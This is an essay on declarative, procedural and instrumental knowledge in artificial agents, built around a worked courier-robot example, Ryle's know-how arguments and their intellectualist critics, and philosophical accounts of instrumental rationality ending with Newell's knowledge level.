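# Declarative, procedural and instrumental knowledge in artificial agents, and what the distinction means for general intelligence

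## The three kinds of knowledge, with one example

Declarative knowledge is knowledge of facts, such as that Turin is in Italy or that a certain door has two buttons. Procedural knowledge is knowledge of how to do something. People show it by doing the thing, whether or not they can put it into words. Instrumental knowledge is knowledge of which actions bring about which outcomes, and an agent uses it to choose means to a goal. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists all use versions of these terms and apply them to people, animals and machines.

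The distinction matters for artificial intelligence because a machine may have one kind of knowledge and lack another. A program can state a rule and then break it, or play a game well without being able to explain its moves. Researchers disagree about which kind of knowledge underlies general intelligence, the ability to do well across a wide range of tasks. They also disagree about whether an advanced system could have all three kinds without pursuing goals of its own.

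### Agents, policies, goals and world models

An agent is a system that takes in information and chooses actions. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Agents Situated in Environments*, count even a thermostat as an agent, since it senses the temperature and switches a heater on or off. Its design embodies a preference for a pleasant room, though the thermostat arguably does not know that it has this preference. A goal is a state of the world that the agent prefers and acts to bring about. Poole and Mackworth treat describing something as having goals as a modelling assumption that may or may not suit the case. It makes sense to describe a drug-sniffing dog as having a purpose, but for another application the same dog may just be part of the surroundings.

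A policy is the rule, explicit or learned, that maps each situation to an action. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes it as π(a | h, g), the probability of taking action a given the task g and the history h of everything the agent has observed and done so far. Including g lets one policy serve many tasks, whereas a policy without it gives the same action probabilities for a given history even when the task changes.

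A world model is a representation from which an agent can predict the results of its possible actions. Zhu warns that the term is still loose. Researchers apply it to video generators, learned simulators and models that predict observations and actions together, and a policy can even be viewed as implicitly containing a world model. *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) gives an older and tidier account. It divides a world model into transitions (which action leads from which situation to which), outcomes (what each situation offers) and utilities (how much the agent wants it). Most work on reinforcement learning, the training of agents by trial, error and reward, merges the last two into one reward number. The paper separates them because eating reduces how much an animal wants a food pellet but doesn't change where the pellet is. It therefore counts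 the animal's current wants as part of the model. For artificial agents, it is usually clearer to treat wants separately, as the goal, because whether a machine could have the rest of the model without them is disputed.

### An old pair and a later arrival

Declarative and procedural knowledge are newer names for knowing that and knowing how. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle made the distinction famous in 1949 by denying that knowing how is a form of knowing that, a claim philosophers still argue over. Psychologists and neuroscientists then appealed to Ryle's distinction when they discussed their own findings, according to *Knowledge How*, an entry in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (2026) gives the example of a tennis serve. A player may learn the proper technique as a set of facts, but hitting the serve with timing and precision takes procedural knowledge,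 which comes with practice.

Introductory philosophy courses also teach three kinds of knowledge, but the third is acquaintance, the way one knows one's mother, rather than instrumental knowledge. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) borrows four kinds from educational research: factual, conceptual, procedural and metacognitive. Metacognitive knowledge is knowledge about knowledge, such as which strategy tends to work where. The paper's "procedural" category also includes the criteria for choosing among methods, and some of those criteria would count as instrumental knowledge as defined above.

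The concept of instrumental knowledge comes from the study of goal-directed action, mostly in animals. Psychologists wanted to know when an animal acts for the sake of a result and when it merely responds to a trigger. In *Actions and Habits*, Dickinson and Pérez argue that in goal-directed action the animal must desire the outcome and believe that the action causes it, and that a process of practical inference joins the desire and the belief. Habits do not meet both criteria. *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice* gives much the same criteria, requiring knowledge of what one's actions cause in the present context and a represented goal that steers the choice. Butterfill's lecture notes, *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes*, relate these terms across fields. What philosophers call belief and desire corresponds roughly to what decision theorists call subjective probability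 and preference.

Psychologists of learning call a lever press "instrumental" if the animal performs it for food, even if the press has become pure habit. In their vocabulary, then, behaviour can be instrumental without involving instrumental knowledge.

The three terms can therefore overlap. The older terms, declarative and procedural, classify knowledge by whether an agent holds it as a fact or as a skill. The newer term, instrumental, classifies knowledge by its subject (actions and their outcomes) and its use (achieving a goal). For example, it is a fact that a red button opens a door, and an agent that presses the button to open the door uses that fact instrumentally.

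### A courier robot at a door

Suppose a courier robot has to fetch a parcel from behind a closed door. The red button opens the door with probability 0.9 and the blue button with probability 0.2. The parcel is worth 10, and a press costs 1 whether or not the door opens. The robot may press one button or stay put. The expected value of a press is its average result over many tries, which is the probability of opening times the worth of the parcel, minus the cost:

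- Red: 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8
- Blue: 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1
- Stay put: 0

Red is the best choice. Blue would still be worth a try if the red button fell off.

Suppose there are three robots, each with different knowledge. The *fact robot* has a list of true sentences giving the two probabilities, the parcel's location and value, and the cost of pressing a button. The list contains everything needed to work out the answer, but nothing connects it to the robot's motors, so the robot stands in front of the door and does nothing. Its sentences about the buttons are only declarative knowledge because none of its choices depend on them.

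The *stored-value robot* has three numbers, 8 for red, 1 for blue and 0 for staying put, and a rule to take the action with the highest. It got the numbers by trial and error. After each press it compares the result with the stored number and moves the number a tenth of the way towards the result:

new value = old value + 0.1 × (result − old value)

A red press that works brings 10 − 1 = 9, and one that fails brings −1. With nine successes in ten, the average is 8, so the number for red settles around there. The robot never records whether the door opened or what lay behind it. It has procedural knowledge, in the sense that it can reliably get the parcel.

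Daw and colleagues call this method caching. The agent stores the answer that a search through the possibilities would have given, so it doesn't have to search. This saves almost no computation with one door, but with twenty such doors in a row, a search would have to compare more than a million sequences of presses, which takes far more computation than looking up a number at each door.

The *planning robot* separately stores the two probabilities, the cost of a press, and its current goal, a parcel worth 10. When it reaches the door, it multiplies each probability by 10, subtracts the cost, compares the results, and presses red. This uses instrumental knowledge, but the robot also needs a procedure for doing the sums and another for moving its arm.

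As long as nothing changes, the stored-value robot and the planning robot both roll up and press red, and their values are the same. The stored-value robot looks up the 8, while the planning robot works it out on the spot. An observer could see this difference only after a change.

### Changing one thing at a time

First, the customer cancels the order, so the parcel is worth 0. The planning robot changes one number and recomputes. Pressing either button is now worth −1 and staying put is still worth 0, so the robot stays put the first time. The stored-value robot has no separate entry for the parcel that it could change. It has an 8 stored for "red", so it presses red. Each press now brings −1 and slightly lowers the stored value for that button. With the update rule above, the robot presses red 21 times and blue 7 times before both values fall below zero and it stops, having lost 28 units.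 (Experimenters have run the same test on rats, with food in place of the parcel.) The fact robot updates its list and keeps standing still. This is the right action, but the robot isn't standing still because of the cancellation.

The cancellation doesn't change what the planning robot knows about the buttons. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) distinguishes an ability, which is what a machine can do when the situation calls for it, from a disposition, which is what it does when its abilities are intact. The planning robot could still open the door but no longer does, so only its disposition has changed.

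Next, the original order is restored and an electrician swaps the wires, so that red opens the door with probability 0.2 and blue with 0.9. The robots watch the electrician try each button many times. The planning robot revises its two probabilities, gets about 1 for red and 8 for blue, and presses blue. The stored-value robot can't use the demonstration, because its table has no entry for the chance that a door opens, so it keeps pressing red. Its number for red drifts down from 8 towards the new average of 1, which is also its outdated number for blue. The robot tries blue, and starts to correct its number for blue, only after a run of closed doors pushes the number for red below it.

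Daw and colleagues point out that choices computed from a model respond at once when the routes or the value of the outcome change, while cached values must be relearned, typically through repeated experience of the whole path from decision to result. The planning robot has this advantage only if its model reflects the change, because correct calculations from a wrong model give the wrong answer. If it had missed the electrician, it would have pressed red too. And if its estimate of 0.9 came from a thousand earlier presses, a few closed doors would hardly have changed it.

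Finally, we put the wires back, and a passer-by asks how likely the blue button is to open the door. The fact robot reads out 0.2. The stored-value robot has a value of 1 for blue and can't work out the probability from that, because a button that opened the door with probability 0.4, for a parcel worth 5, would also have a value of 1. The planning robot has the 0.2 in its model, and it can answer if the part that produces speech can read the model. The 0.2 is then both declarative and instrumental knowledge. If only the part that does the calculations can read the model, the robot can act on the number but can't report it.

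| What changes | Fact robot | Stored-value robot | Planning robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody wants the parcel any more | Stands still, as it always did | Fails: keeps pressing, because the 8 has no separate entry for the parcel's worth | Copes: recomputes with a worth of 0 and stays put |
| An electrician swaps the wires while the robots watch | Corrects its list but does not act on it | Fails: presses red until bad results wear the 8 down | Copes: recomputes with the new probabilities and presses blue |
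| Someone asks about the door | Copes: reads the answer off its list | Fails: a value of 1 does not reveal the probability | Copes only if its speech can draw on its model |

Real agents seldom use only one of these methods. Daw and colleagues place the two at the ends of a spectrum, and a common compromise is to search a few steps ahead and use stored values for whatever lies beyond. The stored-value robot's behaviour is also not quite habitual. A habit is a response that a situation triggers, regardless of what the outcome is now worth to the agent. Neuroscientists have often modelled habits as stored values, but *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) reports that more recent accounts question this and tie a habit's strength to repetition alone. A robot with that kind of habit would press red because it had pressed red so often before. It would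 have no stored value for unrewarded presses to lower, so it might well continue past the twenty-eighth wasted press.

### What the evidence has to settle

The robots are hypothetical, so we can simply stipulate that one has one kind of knowledge and lacks another. We need argument and experiment to find out whether real minds and machines can also have one kind without another, and there are three questions to answer.

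The three kinds of knowledge may not be fully distinct. The planning robot seems to be just the fact robot with a goal and a procedure for calculating, in which case instrumental knowledge would be only a combination of facts, skills and goals. Some philosophers go further and hold that skills are also knowledge of facts, of a special practical sort.

An agent may have some of these kinds of knowledge without the others. The stored-value robot, for example, handles one door without a world model. This may stop being possible as the range of goals widens. *General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) proves, under certain assumptions, that an agent competent at enough different goals must have learned a world model. The opposite case is a system that could predict what every button would do but wanted nothing from behind any door. This case matters most for the debate about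 AI without goals.

Three stored numbers are enough for an agent that only ever faces one door and a parcel that always keeps its value. A general agent faces doors it has never seen and goals that change often, so planning seems to suit it better. But planning is slow, and searching a million sequences of presses is a lot of computation for one parcel.

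## Philosophical arguments over whether knowing how is knowing that

The fact robot could recite everything about the buttons and still couldn't fetch the parcel. Gilbert Ryle thought people could be in the same position, and that more facts would not help them. In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946), he argued against the doctrine that an action is intelligent only because the agent considers some truth about how to act and then applies it, and he called its defenders intellectualists. Philosophers now use "intellectualism" for the claim that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is the case, and "anti-intellectualism" for its denial. Ryle extended his case in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), and most philosophers thought he was right for about half a century.

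### The poor chess player

Ryle imagined a good chess player who teaches a poor one every rule, maxim and trick he knows. The poor player memorises them all and still plays badly. The right maxim may not occur to him when he needs it, or he may not see that it fits the position or how to apply it. Ryle concluded that learning a set of truths, however complete, could not by itself make a poor player good.

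An intellectualist might reply that the good player knows further maxims "implicitly", without putting them into words. Ryle answered that a person could know those implicit maxims too and still play stupidly.

Ryle also considered a version of this view that comes close to instrumental knowledge. Much intelligent behaviour consists in taking steps that are likely to lead to a desired result, so knowing how to cook might just be knowing that certain actions tend to have certain results. Ryle objected that a man might accept every such generalisation, and even teach it well, while cooking badly, and that a good cook may never have thought about any of them. He also argued that it takes skill to generalise soundly from experience, which is where people get these generalisations. If that skill were also knowledge of a generalisation, nobody could have made the first one.

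The chess example is more persuasive about the advice players give each other than about truths in general. A strong player might know thousands of facts about particular positions that no one has managed to write down, and Ryle simply called it obvious that these wouldn't be enough to play well either. He needed to cover facts of every kind, so he turned to regress arguments.

### Three regresses

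A regress argument shows that a theory requires an agent to finish an endless series of tasks before doing anything. *Knowledge How* reconstructs Ryle's best-known one from three premises:

- Whenever people do something, they use their knowledge of how to do it.
- Knowing how to do something consists in knowing some truth.
- To use their knowledge of a truth, people must first contemplate that truth.

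Suppose a cook makes an omelette using her knowledge of how to make one. If that knowledge consists in knowing some truth about omelettes, she must first contemplate that truth. But contemplating is also something she does, so it uses her knowledge of how to contemplate. That knowledge consists in knowing another truth, which she must contemplate before the first, and so on without end, so she could never make the omelette. Since people do make omelettes, at least one premise is false. Ryle rejected intellectualism, the premise that knowing how to do something consists in knowing some truth.

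In 1975 Carl Ginet instead rejected the third premise. Someone who leaves a room by turning the knob and pushing the door uses the knowledge that this opens it, without putting that thought to himself. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, who revived intellectualism in 2001, also rejected the first premise. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses knowledge of how to tumble, but a clumsy man who trips does not. If only intentional actions use know-how, the regress stops wherever contemplation is unintentional, as it may be when a driver sees a red light and brakes. Alva Noë, a critic of intellectualism, has suggested that such contemplation could be intentional but unconscious, though there is little reason to think it always is.

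Ginet's reply works, and to accept it, intellectualists only have to give up the idea that a thinker considers a truth before every intelligent act. Some scholars believe that Ryle was attacking only this idea, in which case Ginet was agreeing with him.

Another version of the regress does not involve contemplation. Its third premise is instead that anyone who uses knowledge of a fact also uses separate knowledge of how to use that fact. If this know-how consists in knowing another fact, the cook needs to know how to use that one too, and so on. Intellectualists deny the new premise, comparing the use of a fact to a reflex, which takes no know-how. Stanley adds that if using a fact always took further know-how, using know-how should take further know-how too, and Ryle would face his own regress.

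That is a fair answer to the argument as stated, but it doesn't explain the poor chess player, who has the facts but uses them at the wrong moments. A version of the regress that *Knowledge How* credits to Brian Weatherson starts from this problem. A performance can be intelligent without being intentional, as when a driver remembers to check the blind spot while reversing. If know-how guides every intelligent performance, and applying the right fact is an intelligent performance, then the regress returns. Intellectualists can reply that remembering the blind spot is a sign of know-how, as rings are a sign of a tree's age, and that know-how need not have guided it. But they still have to explain why the right facts come to a good driver at the right time. Another stored fact can't be the whole explanation, because something would have to bring that fact to mind too.

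Ryle took his remaining regress from Lewis Carroll's 1895 puzzle *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. Suppose a pupil accepts "If the light is green, the door is unlocked" and "The light is green", but doesn't see that the door is unlocked. The teacher adds that if both statements are true, then the door is unlocked. The pupil accepts this too, but still doesn't draw the conclusion. The teacher can keep adding such statements forever without getting the pupil to draw it. For Ryle, knowing a rule of inference means being able to move from premises to conclusion, not knowing one more truth.

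Stanley has replied that a pupil like this doesn't really understand the word "if". On one theory of meaning, understanding "if" includes being disposed to draw the conclusion. If so, the pupil doesn't know the premises. But the theory is controversial, and Williamson is one of its critics. It also makes knowing a truth depend on being ready to do something, which is closer to Ryle's position than to the one he attacked.

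Carroll's puzzle shows that any reasoner must take some steps without first looking up a statement that permits them. The planning robot had a procedure for multiplying and comparing. If an engineer had added a description of that procedure to the fact robot's list, the fact robot could have recited the description but not carried it out. But the puzzle concerns reasoning in general, so knowing how to swim could still be knowledge of a fact, provided that the swimmer also has the basic capacity to act on facts.

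### Degrees of skill

In his 1949 book, Ryle also argued that knowing how comes in degrees and knowing that does not. One person can know better than another how to swim, or know only partly how to do it, but nobody partly knows that Turin is in Italy. Skills also improve gradually with training, whereas a person can learn a fact in an instant. Ryle inferred that knowing how and knowing that are different kinds of knowledge.

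The reply, which Carlotta Pavese has developed in most detail, is that knowledge of facts can come in degrees. Someone can know in part who came to a party, or have a better answer to that question than someone else, and this is plainly knowledge of facts. If knowing how to swim is knowing an answer to the question "How could I swim?", it can come in degrees in the same ways.

This deals with half of the argument. Ryle had allowed that a boy who knows some English counties and not others has partial knowledge. He thought that improvement through practice set knowing how apart, and a swimmer may get better over a hundred lengths without learning any new fact that she or her coach could name. Intellectualists say that she is slowly acquiring a practical grasp of the answer to the question of how to swim. They may be right, but they need to explain what a practical grasp is.

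Ryle distinguished skills from habits and counted only skills as know-how. He called the complicated tricks drilled into a circus seal a habit and a recruit's map reading a skill, because the recruit learns to spot and correct his own mistakes. Ryle's "knowing how" is therefore narrower than procedural knowledge as psychologists often use the term, and he probably would not have attributed it to the stored-value robot.

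### The case from grammar and the case from action

In *Knowing How*, the intellectualists Stanley and Williamson (2001) took Ryle to hold that knowing how is an ability, while knowing that is a relation between a thinker and a true proposition (roughly, what a true sentence states). To dispute the claim that knowing how is an ability, they gave the example of a pianist who has lost her arms. She can no longer play but still seems to know how.

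Their positive argument starts from grammar. "Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper" contains a question, "where to find an Italian newspaper". Linguists standardly hold that such a sentence is true if Mary knows a proposition that answers the question, for instance that the kiosk at the station sells them. "Mary knows how to make pasta" has the same structure, so it should be true if she knows a proposition that answers the question "How could I make pasta?" She doesn't need every answer, since one recipe is enough. This gives the analysis that intellectualists defend:

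*S knows how to do something if and only if, for some way w of doing it, S knows that w is a way for S to do it.*

In *Know How*, Stanley (2011) sets out a general theory on which knowing where, when, why or how is always a matter of knowing facts.

The argument is harder to apply to some other languages. French speakers say *Marie sait nager*, literally "Marie knows to swim", with no word for "how". Stanley suggests that the sentence contains an unspoken question. This won't work for Russian, which has a separate verb, *umet'*, that never takes a question or a "that" clause. A Russian speaker can say without contradiction that John knows (*znaet*) how to play the piano but doesn't know how (*ne umeet*) to play it. Intellectualists can answer that the first half means that John knows how people in general play, and the second half that he doesn't know how he himself could.

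That answer is plausible, but being right about the grammar would not settle much. The older version of *Knowledge How* reports an observation by Ephraim Glick, a philosopher who has written against intellectualism. A man whose doctor tells him to jog three times a week knows, in a sense, how to get into shape. A self-taught skier who can't give any useful instructions knows how to ski. English uses the same phrase for both, but only the man's knowledge looks like ordinary knowledge of a fact. Grammar can show what conditions must hold for the sentence about the skier to be true, but not what it is about the skier that meets them.

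The other positive argument concerns intentional action. Katherine Hawley describes Susie, who tries to annoy Joe by smoking. Joe doesn't mind the smoke, but he is infuriated by the way Susie unknowingly taps on the packet whenever she smokes. Susie reliably annoys Joe, but she doesn't know how to annoy him. She seems to lack a correct belief about which of her actions annoys him. Similarly, someone who cuts the right wire by luck hasn't intentionally defused the bomb. Many philosophers conclude that doing something intentionally requires knowing the means, and nearly all sides agree that whoever does something intentionally knows how to do it. Intellectualists say their view explains why intentional action and knowing how go together.

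On this view, knowing how to do something has much the same content as instrumental knowledge, namely that a certain course of action leads to a certain result. The argument is strong for tasks with several steps but weaker for the simplest actions. Kieran Setiya describes a man who does not realise he has recovered from paralysis. The man may clench his fist intentionally without believing that he can. Pavese replies that some degree of confidence may be enough, even without outright belief. Even if knowledge of means always accompanies know-how, know-how may involve something more.

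### The swimmer who sinks

Knowing how to swim might involve more than knowing that some way is a way to swim. An instructor points to someone swimming in a pool and tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." This is true, and the beginner believes her. For some way w, he now knows that w is a way for him to swim, so by the analysis he knows how to swim, even though he would sink if he got into the water.

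Stanley and Williamson answer that the beginner knows the right fact in the wrong way. Philosophers had long accepted that people can think of one thing under different "modes of presentation". For example, someone can think of Venus as the morning star or as the evening star without realising that these are the same planet. Stanley and Williamson hold that a person can likewise think of a way of swimming by pointing at it or by thinking of it practically. On their view, only someone who knows the fact under a practical mode of presentation knows how to swim.

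Stanley later considered dropping practical modes of presentation. "You could swim like that" might mean that the beginner could do so after training or that he could do so as he is now, and perhaps only knowing the second fact counts as knowing how to swim. In Glick's counterexample, Mary, a good swimmer, loses her memory of how she swims, but her body is otherwise unchanged. She watches a recording of herself swimming the day before and learns that she can swim that way right now, yet she would still sink. So intellectualists seem to need practical modes of presentation, or something very like them.

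Critics have complained that nobody knows what practical modes of presentation are. Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, denies that Stanley and Williamson have given any reason to take their proposal seriously. Glick, in *Practical modes of presentation*, disagrees, because the argument from grammar is a reason, and critics have to find the mistake in it. Glick objects instead that the usual explanations of practical thinking fail. It can't be a matter of feeling one's body move, because people also know how to solve puzzles and do calculations. It can't be a memory of what the action feels like either, because a man who last wiggled his ears years ago may have forgotten the feeling and still know how to do it.

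Glick also asks whether the practical thought or the know-how comes first. Suppose a carpenter does have a special practical thought about hammering that an onlooker can't have. He may be able to have it only because he already knows how to hammer. In that case the thought is a product of his know-how, so know-how can't consist in having it.

### Practical thinking as a program

Pavese has done the most to answer these complaints. In *Practical Senses* (2015), she first proposed that a practical way of thinking about a task resembles a computer program for it. *A Theory of Practical Meaning* (Pavese 2017) begins with what she calls elementary operations, the smallest things a system can do, since it cannot carry out any part of one separately. A method breaks a task into operations that are elementary for the system and combines them in ways the system can manage, such as doing one after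 another, repeating one, or doing one only if a condition holds.

Pavese uses multiplication as an example. A machine that can add and store numbers but has no built-in operation for multiplying might use two rules: any number times 0 is 0, and to multiply n by a whole number m greater than 0, the machine multiplies n by m − 1 and then adds n. To find 3 × 4, it works down to 3 × 0 = 0 and then adds 3 four times to get 12. A second machine can do the whole repeated addition as one elementary operation, so it carries out the same instruction in a single step. Both machines get 12, but the instruction to multiply has a different "practical meaning" for each.

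People's elementary operations change with practice. After enough repetition, a person may perform a sequence of six movements as two units of three. Psychologists call this chunking. Pavese, in *Practical Representation*, compares it to an electronic keyboard gaining a button that plays a whole run of notes.

To think of swimming practically is to represent it as a combination of movements that one can already make. A beginner has no such representation and can only think of swimming as "that". Anyone who has the representation can swim, at least in normal conditions, because they can perform every part and put the parts together. The account also explains why learning to swim takes time, and it stops the regresses. A machine that performs addition as an elementary operation doesn't need to know any further truth about how to add.

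One objection is that programmers understand programs without being able to do what their computers do. Pavese offers two answers. The programmer may understand the same meaning as the machine but not *practically*, because the programmer lacks the machine's elementary abilities. Or those abilities may help determine which meaning it is, so that the programmer grasps a different one. On the first answer, the machine and the programmer differ in ability, not in which truth they grasp. On the second, nobody counts as grasping the practical meaning without having the ability, so it's unsurprising that everyone who grasps it can do the task.

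Mosdell makes a related point about elementary operations in *Modeling Practical Thinking*. Wiggling an ear may be elementary for a person. If the person needs a rule to do it and further operations to carry out that rule, the regress starts again. If no rule is involved, the model doesn't explain the person's ability. If the work belongs to parts of the nervous system the person doesn't control, someone still has to explain how those parts produce an action the person does control. Mosdell accepts that the model suits tasks such as adding, following a recipe or assembling flat-pack furniture.

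Pavese's proposal preserves the intellectualist's analysis, but Ryle's main point still holds. Knowing the fact "practically" includes being able to carry out the elementary operations, and that ability isn't knowledge of any truth. A program isn't a truth either, because it consists of instructions, which are neither true nor false. Ryle noticed the same about the recipes in cookery books, which nobody can affirm or deny. An intellectualist can turn the program into a fact by saying "running this program is a way to multiply", but a programmer who can't run the program can know that fact too.

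Machines also pose a problem for Ryle, who held that teachers can impart truths but can only train people in methods. A machine that can already add learns to multiply as soon as someone copies a multiplication program into it. If a system has a few general elementary operations, the difference between having a complex skill and lacking it may lie almost entirely in stored information.

Even so, that information need not be declarative knowledge, which an agent stores in a form it can use for many purposes. A program for multiplying might not help an agent answer questions about multiplication. Intellectualists accept this, since they don't think people can always put their knowledge of facts into words. So know-how could be knowledge of facts, as intellectualists claim, and psychologists could still be right to separate procedural from declarative knowledge.

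### Facts that were never inert

Ryle's arguments rely heavily on the idea that knowledge of a fact has no effect on action until something else puts it to use. Robert Stalnaker rejects this idea. He holds that to believe something is to be inclined to act in ways that would generally get one what one wants if that belief and one's other beliefs were true, so a state that has no effect on action is not a belief.

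Stalnaker's account helps with a puzzling case from sport. When ball players make a catch, their eyes jump ahead to where the ball is going to be, but they believe that they watch it the whole time. They seem to know how to catch without knowing the way they do it. On this account, a player who reliably and intentionally catches the ball this way does believe, in one sense, that it is a way to catch it, because she is disposed to act accordingly. *Knowledge How* concludes that intellectualism about know-how may work best when combined with anti-intellectualism about belief and knowledge in general. The two sides then agree that knowledge and action are closely connected, and the labels they use matter less.

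The account fits an agent that can use its facts in everything it does, but it fits the fact robot badly. The robot's list guides its answers but not its movements, so it's hard to say whether the robot believes that the red button opens the door. The definition also mentions desires, so on a strict reading it's hard to credit any beliefs to a system that wants nothing. On a looser reading, whether the system has a belief would depend only on how it would act if it had a goal.

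Ryle went further and argued that knowing that depends on knowing how. A scientist must know how to investigate in order to discover a truth, and a person who has learned a truth must be able to use it. Suppose a man can recite the distance from Oxford to Henley from a memorised list. He also knows how far Nettlebed is from Henley along the same road, but he can't work out how far it is from Oxford. Ryle would say that he no longer really knows the distance from Oxford to Henley. Ryle called having a fact without being able to use it "museum-possession" of knowledge, as opposed to "workshop-possession".

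Some philosophers argue that knowing that not only depends on knowing how but is a kind of knowing how. John Hartland-Swann took this view in the 1950s, and Stephen Hetherington has defended it more recently under the name "practicalism". For Hetherington, knowing that one is in France is the ability to represent this fact accurately in various ways, such as by believing it, asserting it, justifying it and answering related questions.

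Ryle's examples show that knowing a fact requires some abilities, but not that the knowledge consists in them, just as playing a violin requires arms but doesn't consist in having them. Even if knowing that could be reduced to knowing how, the original distinction would return as one between abilities with many uses and abilities with few. The ability that makes up knowing a distance would be useful in conversation, arithmetic, route planning and many other tasks, whereas the ability to ride a bicycle is useful mostly for riding bicycles. An engineer would still have to decide which kind of ability to build into a machine.

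### Where the question becomes empirical

Philosophical argument alone can show that a set of statements does nothing by itself, so every agent, whether a person or a machine, needs some operations that it carries out without consulting a further statement. It can also show that "knows how" covers more than one condition, so the phrase's grammar can't settle how minds work. But Pavese and a moderate follower of Ryle could agree in advance about every button the three robots will press. Most of their remaining dispute is over whether to count the ability to carry out elementary operations as part of knowing a fact.

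A definition of knowledge cannot settle how much of a skill an agent stores as information, or whether it uses the same information when it speaks and plans. The answers may vary from one agent to another. One sort of evidence comes from amnesic patients, who can improve at a task without remembering that they have practised it. The AI researchers who took up Ryle's terms in the 1970s had the more practical problem of deciding how much of a program's knowledge to write as facts and how much as procedures.

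## Philosophical arguments over instrumental rationality and instrumental knowledge

The planning robot knows that the red button usually opens the door, and its goal is to fetch the parcel, so it presses the red button. Another robot could have the same knowledge and goal but do nothing, if nothing in it connected the two. It would lack instrumental rationality, which means choosing the means that best serve one's goals given one's beliefs. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent could become instrumentally rational by acquiring one more belief or desire. The answer matters for machines too, because on some definitions only a system that acts rationally toward its goals can know anything.

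### The means-end norm

In its simplest form, the norm applies to an agent that intends an end and believes it will reach that end only by taking a certain means. The agent must then either intend the means or give up the end. A man who intends to poison his uncle may believe that he has to buy arsenic first, but it would be odd to conclude that he ought to buy arsenic, since he can also satisfy the norm by abandoning the murder. Philosophers such as John Broome call this the wide-scope reading, because "ought" governs the whole of "if you intend the end, intend the means" and not just its second half.

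Under this norm, whether a choice is rational depends on the agent's beliefs, even if they are false. If the planning robot had not noticed the electrician, it would have pressed the wrong button, but its choice would still have been rational.

Most means are neither certain to work nor strictly necessary, so decision theorists use a more general version. They give each action a an expected utility:

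EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability that outcome o will follow if the agent does a, U(o) is how much the agent wants that outcome, and Σ means summing over all possible outcomes. The norm is to choose an action with the highest total. The planning robot's sums at the door follow this formula. Even if the robot's estimate were wrong, pressing red would still be better than staying put as long as the true chance of opening the door was above one in ten.

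An agent can't rank its actions from knowledge alone. Suppose a guard robot has the same two probabilities as the courier, but its job is to keep the door shut, so an open door is worth −10 to it. During a maintenance test, it must press one of the buttons. Red has an expected utility of 0.9 × (−10) − 1 = −10, and blue has 0.2 × (−10) − 1 = −3. The guard therefore presses blue, the opposite of the courier's choice, even though the two robots agree on every fact about the door.

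An agent that is choosing between means also needs probabilities for what would happen if it acted, which may differ from what it should expect when it merely observes something. Suppose a lamp lights up whenever a door opens. A lit lamp is then good evidence that the door is open, but lighting the lamp with a battery won't open the door.

### Why one more belief or desire won't help

A sceptic about morality may hold that moral rules give reasons only to people who want to be moral. James Dreier argued in *Humean Doubts about the Practical Justification of Morality* (1997) that the means-end norm can't depend in the same way on wanting to be instrumentally rational.

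To illustrate his argument, suppose an engineer builds a robot that wants the parcel and believes that pressing red will get it, but never acts on its goals and its beliefs about how to achieve them. The engineer adds the belief "I ought to take the means to my goals." This changes nothing unless the robot is also disposed to do what it believes it ought to do. The engineer then adds a desire to comply with the means-end norm. Pressing red is a means to satisfying that desire, but the robot doesn't take the means to what it desires, so the new desire doesn't lead it to act either. A third desire, to satisfy the second, would fail for the same reason.

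This resembles Lewis Carroll's puzzle about the pupil who accepts every premise but never draws the conclusion, except that here the missing step is an action. Dreier inferred that the means-end norm has a special status. Other reasons may depend on what a person happens to want, but if the authority of the means-end norm did too, wanting something could never give anyone a reason to act.

The argument shows that something in an agent must turn beliefs and goals into action without being another belief or goal. In the planning robot, this is the procedure that multiplies, compares and starts the motor. Ryle's regresses had already suggested this about facts, and Dreier's argument shows that extra motivation doesn't remove the need. But it's less clear that the thing that turns beliefs and goals into action has to be a norm. A thermostat also switches on the heater without consulting a further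 belief, yet we don't consider it unreasonable when it fails to do so.

It's also doubtful that the idle robot wants the parcel, since wanting something plausibly includes being disposed to do what one believes will bring it about. If so, the engineer has only attached a label that reads "wants parcel", and the regress never starts. But that is only because a disposition to act is already part of having a goal, which is close to Dreier's own conclusion.

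### Korsgaard's reply

Christine Korsgaard agrees that the norm is not a truth that agents look up and then apply. But in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, also from 1997, she objects to explaining it through desire. She describes Howard, who needs a course of injections now to live past fifty but refuses because he dreads injections. Howard seems to be rejecting the means to something he wants. But if his end is whatever moves him most strongly, his refusal shows that his end was to avoid the needle, and refusing achieves that. On that view nobody can ever break the norm, so it gives no guidance.

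Korsgaard herself holds that willing an end is more than wanting it. People who will an end commit themselves to bringing it about, which includes taking the means, and they can then fall short through fear or laziness. She also argues that the means-end norm depends on there being reasons to have some ends and not others. If Howard's only reason for his end were that he had adopted it, he could drop it at the sight of the needle without being open to criticism.

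Defenders of the wide-scope reading can reject that last step. They can call a poisoner incoherent for keeping his plan but not bothering to get the arsenic, without claiming that he has any reason to commit murder. That seems right, but Korsgaard's point about Howard still holds, and it applies to machines. An observer who infers a system's goals from its latest action will always find the system rational. The planning robot avoids this problem because it stores its goal separately from the machinery that presses buttons. An engineer inspecting it can therefore tell whether the parcel is no longer its goal or its motor is broken.

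### Newell's knowledge level

Usually an observer can't look inside an agent, or wouldn't recognise a goal there. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, proposed in 1982 that an observer can still attribute knowledge and goals to a system if together they predict what it does.

Engineers can describe the same computer as circuits, as operations on bits, or as a program that manipulates symbols. Newell added a level above the program, the knowledge level, at which an agent has only goals, knowledge and a body that can act. One law, the principle of rationality, governs its behaviour: if the agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. Newell then defined knowledge as whatever an observer can attribute to the agent so that its behaviour follows from this principle. He thus turned the means-end norm into a law for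 predicting what agents do and made it part of the definition of knowledge.

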